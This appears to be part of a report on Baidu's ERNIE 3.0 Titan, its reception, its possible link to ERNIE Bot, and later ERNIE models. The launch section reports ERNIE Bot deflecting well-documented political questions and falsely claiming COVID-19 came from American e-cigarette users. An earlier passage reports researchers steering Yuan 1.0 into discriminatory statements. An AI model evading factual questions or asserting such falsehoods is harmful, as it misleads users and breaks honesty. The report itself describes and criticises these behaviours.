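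Labels have since proved useful for other reasons. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models that were given each document's web address before its text and learned up to 33% faster. Putting a suitable address in the prompt also reduced harmful output. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with labels for content type, language, domain and source. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt. Titan's training left the description out at least half the time, which may have limited this problem.

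A label in the same input as the text can also lose its influence as the text goes on. A few sentences in the style of an internet forum can lead a model to write like a forum user. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by giving a 3-billion-parameter model something Titan lacks, a separate channel for labels that the model can read as it writes but the text cannot alter. They used 844 labels for features of meaning, compared with Titan's five attributes, and updated them for each segment of a document. The model followed its labels more reliably than comparable models followed prompts, and it better resisted prompts an adversary wrote to counteract them.

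## How was the report received, and what did it pass on to ERNIE Bot?

The first English-language accounts of Titan covered its size, its benchmark scores and the chips it ran on, but not the claim about credible and controllable text. Baidu launched ERNIE Bot 15 months after presenting Titan and did not say in the launch announcement which ERNIE model the chatbot used. It was plausibly Titan, but there is little evidence for this.

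### The first accounts of Titan

Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory presented Titan at a press conference on 8 December 2021, about two weeks before the report. According to Synced, they described it as a way to make AI cheaper to apply. They said existing models generalised poorly, needed expensive hand-labelled data and cost too much to run. They also said they could compress Titan by up to 99.98% and keep comparable performance. Compression of 99.98% would leave about 52 million parameters, roughly the size of a mid-range student model.

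The speakers also described industrial uses. One system sorted the clauses of a financial contract in about a minute, dozens of times faster than a person. Shanghai Pudong Development Bank and the phone company China Unicom used another for customer service. These examples were drawn from Baidu's whole Wenxin family of models, so they don't show that Titan itself was in use.

Wang Haifeng, Baidu's chief technology officer, came closest to addressing credibility when he said that learning from knowledge gave the model "great interpretability". That would be valuable if users could trace an answer back to a fact in the knowledge graph and check it, but Titan's training on the graph does not make this possible.

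Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, wrote about the report the following month in issue 279 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2022). He picked out the mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips as unusual, and noted the model's scale and its range of benchmark results. His main point was that models like GPT-3 had become a global phenomenon, while many people still talked as if only a few Western companies were building them.

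Clark did discuss accuracy, but he attributed it to the knowledge graph, describing ERNIE 3.0 as a model that uses an external knowledge base to give more accurate answers. A later issue of the newsletter grouped it with DeepMind's RETRO, which looks up passages in a database while generating text. This makes the design sound less prone to factual errors than it is, because ERNIE 3.0 and Titan use the graph only in training.

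### Ethics in Chinese model papers

In March 2021, Clark had complained that a paper on a different Chinese model did not discuss bias or ethics, and called this typical of Chinese research organisations. Ding and Xiao quote and dispute the remark in their study of 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. They found that 12 of the 26 papers or official announcements discussed some question of ethics or governance.

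Ding and Xiao's count uses a broad definition that includes environmental harm. They mention Titan in that context because its distillation method reduces computation and therefore carbon emissions. They do not cite Titan in their discussions of bias and misuse, or mention its claim to credible text.

Two other Chinese teams had gone further two months before the Titan report. Inspur's researchers showed how a user could steer Yuan 1.0 into discriminatory statements. When they gave it opinions about traditional patriarchy, for example, the model generated a statement that women's fertility was the basis of their social status. Alibaba's M6-10T team warned about fake news and described trying to remove hate speech, terrorism and pornography from the training data. The team admitted that some would remain, and recommended restricting access to models trained on less familiar data. Titan's makers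 therefore had recent examples, from both China and DeepMind, of how to discuss harmful output.

Ding and Xiao also compared the models' terms of use. In January 2023, they found four publicly accessible systems, including Baidu's Wenxin platform, which offered the ERNIE and PLATO series. The user agreements prohibited harmful content and disclaimed responsibility for the models' output. Inspur and the developers of GLM-130B also required applicants to describe their background and intended use, but Baidu had no similar screening. A user agreement gives a company grounds to act against misuse but does little to stop someone who ignores it.

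### A smaller model overtakes Titan

Titan's size soon mattered less. Ding and Xiao write that the race to build ever larger models slowed after DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022. Chinchilla's results suggested that more training data could matter as much as more parameters.

GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua University and its partners, fits this pattern. It has 130 billion parameters, half as many as Titan, and by 3 July 2022 it had trained on more than 400 billion tokens, split equally between Chinese and English. AMiner's *GLM-130B* reports a zero-shot advantage over Titan of 24.26% on seven datasets from CLUE, a collection of Chinese language-understanding tests, and 12.75% on five from the related FewCLUE.

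Those are large margins for a model half Titan's size. GLM-130B beat GPT-3 in English by much less, 4.0% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 0.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, but these suggest that Titan was weaker in Chinese than GPT-3 was in English.

Insufficient training is the most likely explanation, since Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory had tested Titan before its pre-training was finished. It is hard to say how much training it had received. Ding and Xiao give two figures for Titan's total computation, and they differ by a factor of more than seven. Their table lists 4.2 × 10²² operations, while their text gives 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the second figure is

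3,634 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²³

The larger figure comes from the Titan report's 28-day estimate for GPT-3. The smaller figure may be wrong too, because the same table lists 4.6 × 10²² operations for GLM-130B, while a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 3.1 × 10²³ for 130 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens. Neither figure is reliable enough to estimate how many tokens Titan had been trained on.

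The test format could also explain some of the gap. Titan's score on the idiom test CHID rose by almost nine points when its team changed the matching procedure, so two teams can get different results from equally good models. The comparison also covers only 12 datasets, while Titan's team reported zero-shot results on 29. GLM-130B's developers called their results intermediate, but released the model and evaluation code so others could repeat the tests.

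The comparison of the models' abilities suggests that Titan's size did not make it the best Chinese model for long, but it doesn't show whether the credibility ranker could pick out the better of two texts.

GLM-130B was also easier to run. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, its parameters take up 260 gigabytes and fit on one server with eight 40-gigabyte processors. Titan's would take up 520 gigabytes and need at least two such servers. This hardware requirement is relevant to which model Baidu later used for a public chatbot.

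### Which model was behind ERNIE Bot?

Baidu's launch announcement of 16 March 2023 is the best evidence of what, if anything, ERNIE Bot took from Titan, but it is vague. Baidu (2023) wrote that it had built the chatbot on its in-house models ERNIE and PLATO, a family of dialogue models, but gave no version or parameter count for either. The name "ERNIE" does little to identify the model, because Baidu described ERNIE in the same announcement as a "model platform" that had grown out of the original 2019 model.

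Other writers have filled the gap with different models:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 3.0 | July 2021 | 10 billion | Understanding and writing text |
| PLATO-XL | September 2021 | 11 billion | Dialogue |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 260 billion | Understanding and writing text |
| ERNIE 3.0 Zeus | 2022 | 1.5 and 10 billion in the downloadable versions | Writing text |

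The evidence that ERNIE Bot was based on the 10-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 is weak. Accounts that name this model rely on Sun and colleagues' July 2021 paper describing it. That paper appeared 20 months before the chatbot, so it cannot show what Baidu used in 2023.

iiab.live's *Ernie Bot*, an encyclopedia entry from soon after the launch, names Titan as the base. The entry dates the launch to 17 March, a day late, so it is not a very careful source. Others combine Titan with PLATO-XL while acknowledging that Baidu did not disclose the chatbot's size. This pairing fits Baidu's announcement best, since it has one model from each family and Titan was the largest ERNIE language model Baidu had described in detail. But it is still an inference from the family names.

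Zeus also fits the announcement, because it belongs to the ERNIE family and is newer than Titan. Baidu's technical documentation page *训练与预测* ("Training and Prediction") explains how to download the two smaller versions, train them and use them to write text. A model of that size would have been much cheaper to offer to the public than Titan. Baidu could also have trained a new model for the chatbot without publishing a paper about it.

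PLATO's part in the chatbot is better established, although its size has caused confusion. Before the launch, ChinaTalk published a translation of a Chinese article that said PLATO-XL had 100 billion parameters and outperformed dialogue models from Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Ding and Xiao give the size as 11 billion. The larger figure is probably a mistranslation of 百亿, which means ten billion but is literally "a hundred hundred-millions". China Daily also mentions a "hundred-billion-parameter" dialogue model from Baidu, probably for the same reason.

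### The methods Baidu named

Baidu listed six training methods for ERNIE Bot:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer.
- Prompt learning, a loose term for training a model to respond to instructions or other cues in its input.
- Knowledge enhancement, Baidu's long-standing use of structured facts.
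- Retrieval augmentation, which supplies the model with search results.
- Dialogue augmentation, which China Daily describes as memory, understanding of context and planning in conversation.

Baidu's list doesn't include either of Titan's two losses by name. This is only weak evidence that ERNIE Bot didn't inherit their effects, because Titan's makers applied the losses in pre-training and most of the list concerns later stages. If Baidu started from Titan's parameters, ERNIE Bot inherited whatever the model had learned from the losses. "Prompt learning" could also cover something like Titan's descriptions of genre and topic, since a soft prompt is a kind of learned prompt.

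The credibility ranker, by contrast, only helps if someone runs it on finished candidates. Baidu did not mention such a step at the launch, and human feedback does a similar job better. In the usual method, people compare several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to score well with that model. Unlike the labels for Titan's ranker, these comparisons record which answer is better, and the chatbot itself learns from the scores. Human feedback doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because people can still prefer a fluent answer that is wrong to a clumsy one that is right.

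Baidu came to emphasise search as a way to improve accuracy. In November 2023, China Daily credited the combined use of the search engine and the language model with more accurate and up-to-date answers. Search addresses a weakness of Titan, which received no outside evidence when it was tested on factual questions. A model can use search results to correct a fact it has stored wrongly, and a user can check the source if the chatbot shows it. The answer can still be wrong if the search engine finds unreliable pages.

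### Launch claims, errors and refusals

Baidu announced that ERNIE Bot could give "accurate, logical, and fluent responses approaching human level". This claim is close to the Titan report's definition of credible text as coherent, clear and true, but the announcement contained no test results to support it. Baidu also acknowledged in the announcement that such models were far from perfect, and Robin Li said the company would use user feedback to improve the chatbot.

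The demonstration was not much evidence either, because Li introduced the chatbot in March through a scripted video (Fortune, 2023). Baidu's shares fell 10% that day, then rose 14% the next after bank analysts tried the chatbot and liked it. In June, Baidu said a newer version was better overall than OpenAI's chatbot built on GPT-3.5, and better than GPT-4 at several tasks in Chinese. In October, Li demonstrated the latest version live and told the audience it was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". These claims were about general ability, which can improve while a model still repeats common falsehoods.

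Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, after Chinese regulators approved it. Journalists who tested it that year found that it refused or deflected questions about Xi Jinping, the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the persecution of Uyghurs and the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests, sometimes suggesting another topic. But it did answer a question about the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19, saying that it came from American e-cigarette users.

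That answer illustrates why refusals are a poor measure of truthfulness. The chatbot avoided questions with well-documented answers and responded to another with a falsehood. Chinese law prohibits internet companies from publishing, for example, content that harms the country's dignity and obscene, fraudulent or defamatory material. A company that breaks the rules can lose its licence, so Baidu has a strong reason to prevent such output. Some of these rules protect users, and others protect the government from criticism.

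The refusals are also unlikely to come from Titan's two losses. None of the five attributes in Titan's descriptions marks a subject as forbidden, and the ranker would give a plain account of Tiananmen Square a high score if people wrote such accounts more often than ERNIE 3.0 did. Baidu could have produced the refusals with fine-tuning, human feedback or a separate filter on questions and answers, but the journalists could see only the result.

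### The latest ERNIE models

Baidu's newest models have moved away from Titan's design. *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) introduces a sparse model with 280 billion parameters, slightly more than Titan, that uses 14 billion of them for each token. Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens, about 84 times as many as GLM-130B had been trained on by July 2022. Because Baidu trained the model from scratch, it contains none of Titan's parameters, although Baidu could have reused ideas or data from Titan.

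Baidu's release page for the model has sections on architecture, pre-training and evaluation, but none on safety. The company released the parameters from the end of pre-training, before any of the later training in which developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who builds a chatbot on this version has to add that training.

Baidu followed it with a further-trained version, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview. Developers could use this version through Baidu's cloud service from 11 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). On 24 November, Baidu also released the model's parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. The further training was for coding, office-type knowledge work and agent tasks, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token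 context* (2026).
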